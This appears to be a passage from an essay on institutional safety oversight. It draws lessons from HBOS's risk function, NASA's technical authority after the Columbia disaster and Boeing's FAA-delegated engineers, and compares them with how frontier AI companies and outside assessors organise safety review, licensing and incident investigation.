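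Suppose a bank's model predicts that 200 of 20,000 borrowers will default in a year, and 400 do. A reviewer must be competent enough to tell whether the model is faulty or the year was unusually bad. The reviewer's bonus must not depend on how much the bank lends, or the reviewer will be tempted to blame a bad year. The reviewer also needs enough influence to make the lending department change the model if it is faulty. At HBOS, Group Risk often lacked that influence, and the risk staff in the divisions had the wrong incentives.

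The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists several related documents that regulators withdrew the same day. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still calls for effective challenge and for expertise, independence and standing in the organisation. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

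In other ways the new guidance is weaker. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It accepts that a bank may have an urgent business need to use a model before anyone has finished checking it, and says the bank should then consider limiting the model's use. It also says that the quality of a check depends on its rigour rather than on where the checkers sit in the organisation. That may be true of a single check, but at HBOS, whether anyone acted on the checkers' findings depended largely on how the bank was organised.

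The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast, and it leaves banks to work out their own controls. The invented bank would therefore have more detailed official advice on its mortgage-scoring model than on its refund agent. Frontier AI companies could still use the idea of effective challenge as a simple way to examine a safety team's position. A team paid largely in company shares may lack the right incentives, and one that only advises may lack influence.

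### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

Foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 earlier flights for which there were pictures, and the shuttles had always come home. Managers gradually came to treat it as a repair job between flights rather than a danger. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The board noted that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA's usual rule required proof that it was safe. James's team faced a similar burden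 of proof when it studied whether its company should slow down.

NASA had promised to launch a part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline. The shuttle programme funded the safety staff who were checking it. It was also responsible for cost and schedule, and it could waive its own technical requirements.

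The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 recommended moving the power to waive safety requirements from the shuttle programme to an independent technical authority. The authority would also be responsible for the requirements themselves, decide what counted as an abnormal event and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. A presidential commission had already asked for more independent safety staff after the Challenger disaster of 1986, but the board found that NASA had never really made them independent.

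NASA created a technical authority, and a separate engineering centre to investigate problems. In 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until NASA had redesigned another piece of foam, but they accepted that the crew could shelter on the space station if the foam damaged the shuttle. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery returned safely.

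NASA's new system did not give safety officials the final decision, but in 2006 Griffin had to overrule them openly and take responsibility himself, and the chief engineer got a promotion the following year. At HBOS, Moore could not even get his warning into the minutes. Outsiders don't know enough about the pauses of 2026 to tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic work more like HBOS or like NASA in 2006.

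### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Unlike NASA, which was checking itself, Boeing has an outside regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify each type of aircraft before airlines can fly passengers in it. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything for faults, so it lets some Boeing employees do part of the work on its behalf while Boeing pays their salaries.

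Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A US House committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a similar failure in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some Boeing employees who worked on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

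Boeing had strong commercial reasons to treat MCAS as a minor change. It was trying to catch up with a new Airbus model, and it had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of responding employees who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

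In 2019, Boeing arranged for its engineers to report to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of each aircraft programme. A 2020 law required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and made it illegal for Boeing's managers to interfere with them. In 2024, an expert panel set up under that law found that managers had less opportunity to interfere than before, but said they could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

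Anthropic does not set the salaries of the METR staff working inside it, so they have less to fear from its managers than Boeing's engineers did from theirs. But METR's staff can only report what they find, while Boeing's engineers were part of a process that could keep an aircraft on the ground. An AI company could have assessors with both independence and influence over releases if a law gave outside assessors a say in whether a model is ready.

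### What has no close match in AI

Each of these organisations put the people who checked risks under someone responsible for growth, costs or a schedule. Moore reported to the finance director, NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme, and Boeing paid the engineers who checked its aircraft for the FAA. Deadlines and targets made the problem worse in every case. OpenAI's safety staff now come under the head of research, which is probably a similar arrangement.

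The evidence on whether organizations punish people for raising warnings is more mixed. Moore lost his job, but KPMG found no sign that this was because of his warnings, and OpenAI denies that it dismissed three researchers over theirs. At NASA, managers could ignore the engineers' requests without punishing anyone. Ignoring warnings may be more common than dismissing the people who give them, and it leaves less evidence for journalists to find.

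Licensing is one difference between aviation and frontier AI. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months while Boeing changed the software and pilots trained on it. An engineer at an aircraft maker who warns that a fault could get a plane grounded can therefore point to a precedent. No American law requires a frontier AI company to get a certificate before it sells a model. The European Commission's power to order an AI model off the EU market dates only from August 2026.

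AI also has no equivalent of an accident investigator. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board sends its own staff, who can demand documents and interview witnesses. The board does not regulate or punish airlines, so it can criticise the regulator, the FAA, as freely as Boeing. By contrast, OpenAI chose METR to investigate the Hugging Face breach. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it did not create a board to investigate them.

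Aviation also protects people who report safety problems. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation staff have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA, which funds the system, generally does not penalise someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. NASA can run the system because it does not regulate airlines. An AI researcher who accidentally gives a model too much access has no comparable place to report it, and may reasonably fear for their job.

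Those reports and investigations have given aviation a record that AI companies cannot match, with well over 100,000 accidents in the American files alone. A safety engineer who wants to delay an aircraft can often point to a crash caused by a similar problem. But a long record does not always help. HBOS made bad loans even though bankers had known for centuries that fast-growing lenders do this. At NASA, managers believed Columbia would be fine partly because earlier flights had lost foam and landed safely.
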